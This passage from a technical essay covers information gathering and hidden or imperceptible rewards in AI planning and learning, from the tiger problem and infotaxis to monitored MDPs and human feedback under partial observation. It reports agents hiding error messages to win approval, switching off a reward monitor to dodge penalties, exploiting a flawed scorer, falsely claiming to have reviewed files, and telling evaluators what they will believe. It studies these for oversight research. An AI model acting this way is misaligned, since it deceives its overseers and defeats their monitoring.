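| three that agree | 99.5% | +9.4 |

The penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize, so opening a door is worthwhile on average only if the agent is more than 91% sure that the prize is behind it. One report is not enough, because it makes the agent right only 85% of the time.

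### What a report is worth

The value of information is how much an agent's expected reward rises if it gets the information before choosing. Suppose the agent must open a door and can listen once first. What it hears raises its expected reward from −45 to −6.5, so the information is worth 38.5, while listening subtracts only 1 from the reward.

A second report does not raise the agent's expected reward if the agent must open a door straight afterwards. The two reports agree with probability 0.745, which gives an expected reward of 6.7. Otherwise they cancel out, and the expected reward is −45. The average is −6.5, the same as after one report. This is because the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway if the reports agree, and neither door is better if they conflict.

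Reports can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the agent can walk away and earn nothing. After one report it would still walk away, because opening a door has an expected reward of −6.5. A single report is therefore worthless, and an agent that evaluated reports one at a time would never listen. With two reports, the agent can open a door if they agree and walk away if they conflict. This earns an average of 0.745 × 6.7, or about 5.0, before subtracting 2 for listening.

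The agent does better still if it can keep listening when reports conflict. If it stops once one side is two reports ahead, it needs 2.7 reports on average, so it earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0 per round. Kaelbling and colleagues find that this policy is optimal when rounds repeat forever and later rewards count for less. In a single round without discounting, the agent should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2. When rounds repeat, the extra listening delays the next prize, so a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three.

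To follow this policy, the agent only has to remember which side is ahead and by how much, so it doesn't need to calculate any probabilities. With a worse sensor, it needs more memory and has to collect more reports before acting. If reports are right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five before it should open a door.

An agent may also listen because its other actions are worse. If it has one action left and no idea where the tiger is, it should listen for a reward of −1, even though it can't use what it hears. Opening a door would give a reward of −45 on average.

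### Actions that steer and probe

In the tiger problem, listening changes only what the agent knows, but many actions change both the world and the agent's knowledge. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of such actions in 1960, which he called "dual control". A controller that does not fully know its system has to steer it toward a goal while probing it to learn how it responds, and the best action for steering may reveal very little about the system.

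Suppose a cart is 1 metre from its target, and its motor is equally likely to be wired correctly or backwards. A push of size u moves the cart u metres in the intended direction if the wiring is correct and u metres the other way if it is backwards. The agent can push twice, and after each push it receives a penalty equal to the square of the cart's distance from the target.

An agent that plans with the average effect of a push, which is zero, sees no benefit in pushing. It leaves the cart where it is, incurs a penalty of 1 twice and never learns how the motor is wired. If it makes a push of 0.1 metres, the cart ends up either 0.9 or 1.1 metres from the target, for an average penalty of 1.01. The agent then knows the wiring, so its second push can take the cart exactly to the target. The test push adds 0.01 to the first penalty on average and reduces the second from 1 to 0.

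This assumes the agent can measure a movement of 10 centimetres. With a noisier position sensor, it would need a larger push to learn as much, and a larger push in the wrong direction would move it further from its goal. The best push depends on both effects, so the agent cannot choose how to steer separately from how to probe.

### When the agent can estimate first

Probing is never worthwhile in problems with linear dynamics and sensors, Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, and quadratic costs, which grow with the square of the error. Under the separation principle, the agent can first calculate its best estimate of the state and then act exactly as it would if that estimate were true.

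A cart with known wiring shows why. Suppose the agent's estimate of the position is x̂, with an error variance of P, and a push adds u to the true position x. The expected squared distance from a target at zero is then

E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + P.

The best push is u = −x̂, the same as if the estimate were exact. The uncertainty adds P to the cost, but no push can change P. The agent knows how far each push moves the cart and can subtract this from later readings, so its future estimates will be equally accurate whatever it does. This no longer holds when the wiring is unknown, because the effect of a push then depends on the push multiplied by a hidden variable, which makes the combined system nonlinear.

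The assumption of a linear sensor with fixed noise does not hold in the tiger problem. If the agent listens, it gets a report that is 85% accurate, but if it opens a door, its next observation is no better than chance. Its actions affect how much it will know, so listening can be worth the penalty in reward.

The reward is also not quadratic, which would matter even if the agent received an accurate report at every step without a penalty. An agent that was 85% sure and treated its best guess as true would open a door and receive an average reward of −6.5. In the original problem, this agent would never listen, because listening is useless to an agent that assumes it already knows where the tiger is.

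### Routes that stay near landmarks

Exact planning over beliefs is easy with two doors but rarely possible for a robot, so engineers give it simpler ways to gather information. One is to choose a route along which the robot can keep checking its position. Underwater robots can't use satellite positioning, and cheap ones soon lose track of where they are. In *High level strategy for revisiting objects with low cost AUVs*, Nico, Jaulin and colleagues (2019) use a map from an earlier survey to plan routes for these robots to revisit an object on the seabed, such as a wreck or a mine.

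For each landmark on the map, the planner calculates every position and heading from which the robot's sonar would detect it. It then works backward from the target using backprojections, as in the peg-in-hole problem, to find landmarks that the robot is sure to reach despite errors in its heading. At each landmark the robot corrects its position before setting off for the next. The landmarks may all look alike to the robot, so it has to rely on the plan to know which one it has reached.

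In their examples, the sonar reaches 20 metres ahead and covers 20 degrees to either side, and the heading can be wrong by 5 degrees. A robot that starts from a known position and heads straight for a small landmark is therefore sure to detect it only if the landmark is within about 78 metres of the starting point. A robot heading straight for a target 400 metres away could miss it by 35 metres. A longer route with a landmark every 70 metres would be safer. Earlier roboticists called this approach "coastal navigation", by analogy with ships that navigate without satellite positioning.

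### Looking and touching before a grasp

*Pre-image Backchaining in Belief Space for Mobile Manipulation* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) applies the same kind of backward planning to a robot that handles objects, but the goals and subgoals are conditions on the robot's beliefs. For example, a goal might be for the robot to believe with probability above 0.95 that the cup is in the cupboard. To pick up an object, the robot must be sufficiently sure that the object is close to its most likely position. If it is not, the planner adds an action that gathers information.

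The planner works out how sure the robot must be before an observation to be sure enough after it. Suppose a grasp succeeds if the object is within 2 centimetres of its estimated position, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The chance of success is then 38%. One look with a camera whose error has the same standard deviation raises it to 52%. Several more looks might be necessary, so touch, which is more precise, may be the better choice. But if the robot reaches for an object whose position it hardly knows, its hand will probably miss and it will learn little.

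In simulation, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez compared three strategies for gathering this information:

| Ways of gathering information | Average number of actions |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 73 (estimated) |
| Trial grasps only | 6.80 |
| Camera and trial grasps | 4.93 |

Combining looks with trial grasps works best because a look narrows down the object's position enough for the next trial grasp to touch it. The planner finds this order from the conditions on each action, without a separate rule to look first. The comparison is preliminary, and the figure for the camera comes from formulas, not complete runs. The uncertainty was also limited to the area within the arm's reach, which helped the strategy that used only trial grasps.

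The planner saves time by planning as if each action will have its intended effect, with a larger penalty for actions that fail more often. The robot updates its belief after every action and makes a new plan if the old one no longer applies. In one run, a real robot first planned to drive to a table, look at a box and pick it up. When it arrived, it detected a soup can in the way, so it made a new plan and moved the can first.

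### Infotaxis

An agent with little information about where its target is may do well to make gathering information its immediate goal. A moth following a scent through turbulent air meets scattered patches of odour with long gaps between them, and the strength of the scent at any moment does not show which way the source lies. *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) proposes a policy for this problem that chooses each move for the information it is likely to provide.

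The agent keeps a belief about where the source is and updates it after every step, whether or not it detects any odour. It then considers moving to each neighbouring cell or staying put, and chooses the option with the largest expected fall in entropy. For cell j, the expected change is

ΔS(j) = −P(j) S + (1 − P(j)) [ρ₀ ΔS₀ + ρ₁ ΔS₁ + ρ₂ ΔS₂ + …].

Here S is the current entropy and P(j) is the probability that the source is in cell j. If the agent finds the source in cell j, all its uncertainty disappears, which gives the first term. Otherwise it detects k patches of odour with probability ρₖ, and its entropy changes by ΔSₖ. The first term favours cells where the source is likely to be, and the second favours cells where the agent will learn most if the source is not there. Detections are more frequent near the source, so seeking information tends to lead the agent toward it.

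In simulations without wind, the infotactic agent's average search time grew in proportion to the starting distance when that distance was large. For an agent that waited at each place to measure the average concentration, search time would grow exponentially with distance. The infotactic agent spiralled outward until it detected something. With wind, it zigzagged upwind and made wide sweeps across the wind when it lost the scent, much as moths do. Vergassola and colleagues caution that similar paths do not show that moths make decisions in the same way.

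They also ran the search on measurements of dye in a turbulent jet of water. Patches of dye hold together, so one detection makes another more likely, but the agent treated all detections as independent. It still found the source, but took about twice as long as it would have if the detections had been independent.

### Less uncertainty does not always mean a shorter search

Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, tested infotaxis in one to four dimensions without wind. In almost every setting, fewer than 0.1% of its searches failed to find the source. Simpler policies, such as heading for the most likely position, typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%.

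The exceptions occurred when the source was strong and the search area small, because the agent could sometimes work out the source's exact position from a distance. Its entropy was then zero, so no move could reduce it, and the agent could wander in a loop without reaching the source. An engineer can easily fix this by programming the agent to go to the source once it knows the position. But the failure shows that entropy doesn't measure distance to the source, even though the time needed to reach it depends on both uncertainty and distance.

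Loisy and Eloy therefore propose space-aware infotaxis, which chooses the move that minimizes the expected value of

J = log₂(D + 2^(H−1) − ½).

D is the expected distance to the source in steps, and H is the entropy in bits. If the source is equally likely to be in any of 2^H cells, checking them one by one takes about 2^(H−1) steps on average, so the expression in brackets is a rough estimate of the remaining search time. Compared with infotaxis, this rule shortened searches by 10–50% in one dimension, 5–15% in two and 2–3% in three. It did almost as well as a neural network trained to find a near-optimal policy, in the cases where one was trained. But the rule was unreliable in two and three dimensions when the source was very weak, because the agent could return to its starting point and get stuck there.

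Loisy and Eloy also dispute the 2007 paper's argument for infotaxis, which derives a minimum search time from the agent's current entropy. That minimum holds only if the agent detects nothing on the way, and searches with detections can be faster. They find that the shape of the value function better explains why infotaxis works. An agent with low entropy can usually choose actions that suit the true state, so reducing entropy tends to help even though it is not the goal.

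Near-optimal policies are near-optimal only for the model used to compute them. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, computed such policies assuming that detections are independent, then tested them in a detailed simulation of turbulence, where detections are correlated. In strong wind, the near-optimal policies usually still found the source faster than either kind of infotaxis. Without wind, where the correlations were strong, space-aware infotaxis did much better than the near-optimal policies, and the best version of it was often plain infotaxis.

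Extra sensing can also be harmful when observations are correlated. Heinonen and colleagues found that taking readings more often than the agent moved made its searches slower. The tiger problem shows how this can happen if the second report is only a copy of the first. An agent that treats the two as independent will be 97% sure of the tiger's position when it should be 85% sure. It will open a door expecting a reward of 6.7 but will lose 6.5 on average.

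*Olfactory pursuit* (2026) extends the problem to a source that moves. If the agent detects no odour, its best strategy is to search at random. A spiral suits a fixed source because cells the agent has checked stay ruled out, but a moving source can return to them.

### Language-model agents on a hidden map

Infotaxis and the tiger policy both have information gathering built in, but an agent based on a language model has to work out for itself when to explore. Arghal, Chen and colleagues planned to test such agents on partly hidden grids, but the agents did so badly that the researchers moved their main experiments to fully visible grids (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

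The agent had to find a goal square in a grid whose cells were hidden until it saw them. It could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked its view, and any cell it saw stayed visible on the map for the rest of the run. It also received its past actions and the full conversation so far, so it did not have to remember the layout.

The main model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends that were already on its map. Neither giving it more time to reason nor showing it its earlier reasoning fixed this. It reasoned almost entirely about its next step and hardly ever about what it had already tried. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, did not walk into walls but otherwise made the same mistakes.

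Going to a known dead end is a mistake because the move neither brings the agent closer to the goal nor reveals a new cell. The experiment does not show how much these mistakes hurt performance, because Arghal and colleagues report no success rates for the hidden grids and do not compare the agents with a good exploration policy. They suggest that the models had not been trained on similar problems, but they did not test this. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

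Arghal and colleagues report that on fully visible grids, where exploration was unnecessary, GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time when the grid was 7 cells wide and 78.7% when it was 15 cells wide. To find out why it made mistakes, they trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the agent often acted sensibly on an inaccurate picture of the grid, even though the whole grid was visible. Some matches would occur by chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

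Agents can also fail to gather information when doing so is easy and the task plainly requires it, as in the file reviews studied by Smyth and colleagues. Agents that skipped files and falsely claimed to have reviewed them all missed more defects than agents that opened every file. Part of that difference may come from less careful work in general, so it can't all be attributed to the unopened files.

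## Goals whose achievement the agent does not perceive

An agent can pursue a goal without ever observing whether its actions advanced that goal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a donor in Dominica who sends money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. The donor usually cannot see the result when it happens, and may never see it. A planner that already knows what each state is worth can act well without such feedback. The lack of feedback is a greater problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and most methods assume that it sees the reward after every action.

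### Imperceptible and unobservable rewards

The donor's reward is imperceptible because it is not among the donor's observations, but the donor could still investigate it by travelling to the region or paying for a survey. An unobservable reward, by contrast, is one about which no experiment gives any information.

In Kosoy's first example, the agent cannot observe its reward. It begins in a state worth 1/2 and can then move between a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. It has two actions, left and right. One always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, but the agent does not know which. Its sensor gives the same reading in every state.

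The agent knows the value of each state, and no mistake is permanent because it can switch actions at any time. It still cannot learn which action to take, because each possible history has the same probability under both hypotheses.

### What an expected reward conceals

The agent could try to avoid the problem by calculating its expected reward, given its history, and treating the result as a perceived reward. This doesn't change any policy's expected total reward, but it does change the policy's regret, which is how far that total falls short of what an agent that knew the true environment would get.

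Suppose the two hypotheses in the example are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step whatever the agent does, so every policy has an expected total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the right action would earn 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5.

After the replacement, the better-informed agent also gets 1/2 at every step, because the new reward is calculated as if the agent did not know how the environment behaves. Its total is 5, so the regret appears to be zero. A designer who only wants the policy with the highest expected reward can use the replacement safely. However, the replacement cannot be used to show that an agent will learn, because even an agent that learns nothing appears to have zero regret. Kosoy adds that the new reward is a more complicated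 function, which may make a general-purpose learning algorithm much slower.

### Rewards on observable consequences

Kosoy solves this by attaching rewards to what a state could lead the agent to observe, not to the state's name in a model. Two states count as the same instrumental state if each sequence of future observations has the same probability from either state, whatever policy the agent follows. The good and bad states in the example are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The same is true of any two positions of a cart whose only sensor measures velocity. Success and failure of the donor's goal can have different rewards, because a visitor would observe different things depending on whether the person had lived.

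The reward must also respect probabilistic mixtures. If θ and θ′ are instrumental states and p is a probability, then

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p R(θ) + (1 − p) R(θ′).

For example, suppose an agent has a box with two buttons. The agent presses one button, a light shows green or red, and the box then stops working permanently. A designer wants to give a reward of 1 if both buttons would have shown the same colour and 0 otherwise.

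Suppose two factories make boxes with two buttons, and each box works only once. Half of the first factory's boxes always show green, and the other half always show red. In half of the second factory's boxes, only the left button shows green, and in the other half, only the right button does. With a box from either factory, the agent sees green with probability 1/2 whichever button it presses. The two mixtures are therefore the same instrumental state, yet the designer's reward averages 1 for the first factory and 0 for the second. No experiment on a box could detect the difference this reward depends on. If each box worked twice, the agent could press both buttons, and the reward would be acceptable.

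Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous. This rules out a reward that is 1 if a lamp will ever light and 0 otherwise. A lamp that first lights after a million steps behaves almost exactly like one that never lights, but the reward would be 1 instead of 0.

### Every such reward has an experiment

Kosoy's Theorem 1 proves that the rewards that meet these conditions are exactly the ones that an agent can estimate by experiment. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, in any environment, together with a rule that turns the resulting history into a score within fixed limits. The theorem has two directions:

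- The average score of any such experiment is a continuous reward that respects mixtures.
- For any continuous reward between 0 and 1 that respects mixtures, some such experiment has an average score equal to the reward of the state in which it began. The scores can be kept between −2 and 2.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, but a single score may be far from the true reward. Edward Moore's four-state machine shows how an agent can estimate a reward without being able to identify the state. When the lamp is off, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Button 0 lights the lamp from states 1 and 3, while button 1 lights it only from state 3.

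Suppose state 1 has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The agent can toss a coin to choose a button. It scores 2 if it presses button 0 and the lamp lights, −2 if it presses button 1 and the lamp lights, and 0 if the lamp stays dark.

| Starting state | Score with button 0 | Score with button 1 | Average score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
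| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment also changes the machine's state, so the score is an estimate of what the state was worth before the agent interfered.

### A box that looking disturbs

Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants to make paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms and mice that cause damage. Levers on the outside control the arms, and sounds from the box only hint at what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the arms move wildly and ruins whatever they have made. Clippy therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and cannot see the paperclips it is making.

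A simpler version has no mice and two levers. One makes a paperclip with each pull and the other makes only scrap, and Clippy doesn't know which is which. It has 1,000 pulls and wants as many paperclips as possible in the box at the end.

| Policy | Average number of paperclips at the end |
|---|---|
| Look after every pull | 0 |
| Never look, and always pull the same lever | 500 |
| Look once, after the first pull | 999 |

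If the mice sometimes spoil the work of the good lever, one look may not be enough. Each further look gives Clippy information, as listening does in the tiger problem, but it also destroys paperclips, so Clippy has to weigh the value of the information against that loss.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy proves a limit on regret for agents that see the state but not its reward. One example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It sees the colour of every ball but does not know which metal is heavier until it does an experiment. The agent used in the proof picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then does an experiment to estimate the reward before picking again.

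The agent's average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, where N = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. For rewards that the agent perceives, the rate is N^(−1/2). When N is one million, the two rates give 0.01 and 0.001. A rough calculation explains the cube root. An agent that spends a fraction f of its time on experiments loses about f in reward per step to those experiments and about 1/√(fN) to its remaining errors. The total loss is smallest when f is about N^(−1/3), and it is then also about N^(−1/3).

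Kosoy calls a reward semi-instrumental if it depends on the history as well as the instrumental state. For example, if an agent has only a velocity sensor but knows where a cart started, a reward for the cart's position is semi-instrumental. If the agent forgets its earlier readings, no later experiment can recover the reward. Kosoy prefers to model goal-directed behaviour with rewards that depend only on the instrumental state, because every policy, including foolish ones, is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward.

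### Death and self-sacrifice

Kosoy's definitions assume that the agent acts and observes forever, which makes it hard to describe an agent that would die for its goal. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. A designer could represent death as a special observation that the robot never gets while it is working and always gets afterwards. But then all deaths lead to the same future observations, so they are one instrumental state with one reward. The robot could not prefer a death that saves the person to a death that achieves nothing.

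Kosoy considers three remedies:

- The robot could model itself as a "ghost" that still observes the world after its death but can no longer affect it. The person's survival would then make a difference to its observations. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might come to expect this by itself, for instance if it is connected to a camera and the simplest prediction is that the video continues. Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on.
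- The designer could allow unobservable rewards, with many "dead" states that give the same reading but have different values. The robot would then maximize its expected reward according to its prior beliefs. This handles self-sacrifice easily, but there is no longer any guarantee that the robot will learn, and finding the best policy is computationally intractable.
- The robot could take advice from someone who knows which irreversible actions are worthwhile. Dead states could have any rewards, while the rewards of living states would still depend only on observable consequences. Kosoy thought it plausible that such an agent could provably learn, but left the proof to future work.

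Using an adviser seems the most practical remedy, since the designer of a robot bodyguard can say in advance when it should sacrifice itself. However, the robot's judgement about death can then be no better than the adviser's. Such an agent would also help to shut itself down if the adviser recommended it. Kosoy speculates that people who die for others may likewise be relying on what their society has taught them about the value of a world without them. On this account, self-sacrifice makes sense for one person but not for all of humanity, because nobody would be left to give the advice.

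### Unlearnable but not incoherent

Kosoy compares an unobservable reward to a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, when the world behaves the same way whether or not the monster exists. An agent can still pursue such a goal consistently. If the agent in the first example is initially 70% sure that going right leads to the good state, it should always go right, and it can expect a reward of 0.7 per step. Its preferences obey the ordinary rules of expected utility. It cannot improve on the 70%, however, because no observation will ever change that probability.

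A better objection is that the two hypotheses in that example may describe the same world with different labels, since they predict the same observations under every policy. This is persuasive for the monster, because nobody could ever detect it, but not for the bodyguard. After the robot's death, the person's survival makes no difference to anything the robot observes, but it is obvious to everyone else. A reward can therefore be unobservable for one agent and still concern a matter of fact. The agent has to learn that fact from a designer or an adviser, as the slipping robot without a sensor had to do with the probability p.

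### Paying to see the reward

Before Kosoy's work, researchers had studied several simpler versions of the problem. Krueger and colleagues let an agent see its reward immediately in exchange for a fixed penalty, whereas in Clippy's box the penalty for looking depends on what is in the box at the time. In partial monitoring, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options and gets only limited feedback on the payoffs, but its choices do not change the state of the environment.

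*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) studies an agent that sees the state of its environment but sees its reward only through a monitor, which may be a person or a device. The monitor has its own states, which the agent also sees and may be able to influence, for example by pressing a button. The monitor either shows the agent the reward or withholds it. The environment assigns the same reward in both cases, so a household robot that spills water is still penalized when its owner is out and can't tell it so.

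How the agent interprets a blank therefore matters. In one example, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of -10 and moving back gives 2, while a round trip between B and C gives a total of 0. The agent chooses at each move whether to turn the monitor on. If it counts a blank as zero, it can turn the monitor off on the way to A and on again for the way back. Each round trip then appears to give a total reward of 2, but the true total is -8.

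Parisi and colleagues compared five learning rules on a grid of nine cells, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step of monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2. In the two harder versions, some cells also carry a penalty of 10, and in the hardest, the agent can control the monitor only by walking to a button.

| How the agent handles blank rewards | Basic grid | With penalties | With penalties and a button |
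|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as zero | fails | fails | fails |
| Learns nothing from steps with a blank | fails | fails | fails |
| Values task and monitoring separately, maximizes the sum | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Values them separately, puts the task first | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Fills in the average reward it has seen for that action there | optimal | optimal | optimal |

The agent that counted blanks as zero walked through the penalty cells when the monitor was off. The one that ignored blanks used the monitor whenever it could, even though monitoring lowered its reward, and moved at random when the monitor was off. Filling in the average works because a reward seen with the monitor on is good evidence about the same action with the monitor off. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can get from any state to any other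 and can see every reward in at least some circumstances, and if the monitor never reports a false reward.

An agent also needs a reason to switch the monitor on. Many learning algorithms explore by being optimistic about actions they have not tried, which fails if the agent already knows that the informative action is a poor one. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button, and pressing it carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes a small nearby coin might be worth as much as a large distant one, so it takes the small coin every time and never presses the button.

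### Rewards that stay hidden

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a problem as hopeless if the agent can never see any reward. More often, only some rewards are permanently hidden. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent assume the worst about these. In their example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, it gives up on going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

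An agent can become pessimistic too soon, because a reward it has not seen yet may be hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that reserves some episodes for trying to see new rewards and uses the others to earn as much as it can under the pessimistic assumption. They prove a limit on the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best pessimistic policy. This limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing a reward that is visible at all. In tests on 48 problems, the algorithm beat the best earlier method on 43 and matched it on the other five.

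Assuming the worst protects the agent from the snake, but it does not reveal the hidden reward. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proves a result close to Kosoy's first example. Suppose two worlds produce the same reports under every policy but have opposite outcomes, so that a policy with an average score of 0.8 in one can score at most 0.2 in the other. Suppose also that a perfect score of 1 is possible in both. In at least one of these worlds, a learner that never checks an outcome has at least an even chance of ending up with a policy that falls 1/2 or more short of the perfect score, however much other data it has. If the learner can check outcomes by accepting a penalty, the reward is imperceptible rather than unobservable.

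Checking only a few of an agent's results can be enough to train it. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic problems with an automatic scorer that had an exploitable flaw. Training on the flawed scores alone reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. When Wang also checked 5% of the answers, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when all of them were checked. The method predicts the outcome of every answer and uses the checked answers to correct the predictions. Because each answer has a 5% chance of being checked, each error found counts 20 times to represent the errors that went unchecked. As in the experiment on Moore's machine, the individual estimates are noisy but right on average.

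Checking only the final outcome is inefficient when the outcome depends on several hidden events together. Suppose it depends on the product of three events, each equal to 1 or −1, and each has an early cue that correlates with it at 0.6. The outcome then correlates with the three cues combined at only 0.6³, or about 0.22, and not at all with any one of them. An agent that can use resources to observe the individual events gets a much clearer signal about which cues to remember. In Wang's tests with four events, learning from outcomes alone used 87 times as many resources.

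### A judge who sees only part of what happened

When a person supplies the reward, the agent may see everything it did while the person sees only part of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, and a program infers a reward from their choices and trains the agent to maximize it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge from partial observations, the training favours runs that look good to them.

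In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log is empty, the user doesn't know whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user values a success at 6, a failure with an error message at −4, a hidden failure at −6 and not trying at 0. A user who thinks the two explanations for an empty log are equally likely will value it at −3.

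| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

Training on this user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. A user who thought that more than two-thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure would teach it to show errors instead.

A user's suspicion can also cause problems. A successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can produce a long log to prove it did the work. A user who distrusts silence will reward the assistant for the log, even though they would prefer not to read it.

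Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training of this kind leads to the wrong policy, provided each state always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the person sees it. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

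J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs (the return as the person judges it) and a lower J (the true return) than the best policy, so E⁺ − E⁻, the person's average overestimation minus their average underestimation, must be larger. Either the person overestimates the agent more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less while the agent achieves less real value, which is overjustification. The gap would disappear if the person reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's exact policy, because they would then know how often an empty log meant a failure. Lang and colleagues regard these conditions as unrealistic.

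If the program knows what the person believes after each observation, it can correct for some of these errors. But different reward functions can fit the feedback equally well. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the program can learn only an average of the two values from the user's choices. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, values of 6 and 6 fit the feedback as well as 2 and 10, and a program that settled on 10 for the hidden setting would still teach the assistant to hide errors. The program cannot observe such differences in reward. Lang and colleagues took the person's beliefs into account in four cases where ordinary training had failed. This produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

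The program may have only partial information, for instance about what a user thinks or intends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model based only on the latest observation cannot distinguish situations that look alike but have different histories. The paper bases the reward model on belief states instead, which help only if the beliefs are accurate enough.

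### Showing the judge more

The simplest remedy is to improve the judge's view. In an early experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand using people's choices between video clips, and the hand sometimes got credit for a grasp when it was only in front of the ball. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, they fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. *RLHS* (2025) applies the same idea to advice. It simulates what happens after users follow a chatbot's recommendation and asks for their feedback then, rather than asking straight away whether they are satisfied.

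A judge's ranking of an agent's action can change considerably once the judge sees what happens next. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), seeing an action's immediate result moved its rank by an average of 1.95 places, and seeing the whole run moved it by 3.30. In one household task, opening a microwave scored 0.18 at first, 0.66 once the judge saw the agent heat a mug in it, and 0.76 with the full run.

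If we cannot improve the judge's view, the program can try to model what the judge believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that if we know a person mistook the robot hand's position for a grasp, we should treat their approval as approval of grasping. They model beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, because people do not form probabilities over whole sequences of states. The feedback then determines the person's values if their beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate the features. The work is theoretical, and building an accurate enough model of a real person's beliefs remains an open problem.

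Without such a correction, a more capable agent may make matters worse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, any sufficiently robust and capable agent will give the answers the evaluator would believe rather than the ones the agent itself has reason to think are true.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when small language models train every night on the day's work that their users seemed to approve of. A separate selection model read the users' reactions and chose which attempts to train on. In a shopping task, the simulated user knew whether each purchase was right. There, the final version of the selection model kept four of five models close to the performance of models trained on the true outcomes for the first two weeks, but they declined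 later. In a customer-service task, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The selection model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

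## Whether a goal concerns the agent's perceptions or the world

A goal about an agent's sensor readings and a goal about the world call for the same actions as long as the sensors work as the agent expects. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees and someone who only wants the thermometer to read 20 will both turn up the heating. The two goals can call for different actions if the thermometer is wrong, or if the agent could make it wrong. One view is that agents always pursue goals about their perceptions, because they have nothing else to compare with what they want. Another is that a goal can concern a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model of the world that it infers rather than senses directly.

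### A thermostat beside a lamp

The first view is known as perceptual control theory. In *Living Control Systems*, William Powers describes purposeful behaviour as a loop. The agent compares its sensor's signal with a reference signal, which represents the value it wants. The difference drives an action that brings the sensor's signal closer to the reference.

Suppose a room would be at 5 degrees without heating, and a thermostat set to 20 adds 100 degrees of heating for each degree by which its reading falls short. With T for the room's temperature and y for the reading,

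T = 5 + 100(20 − y).

If the sensor is accurate, the reading y equals the room temperature T, and both settle at 19.85 degrees. If a lamp beside the sensor warms it by 5 degrees without warming the room, the reading becomes T + 5. The loop then settles with the reading almost unchanged at 19.9 degrees and the room at 14.9, about 5 degrees colder than before.

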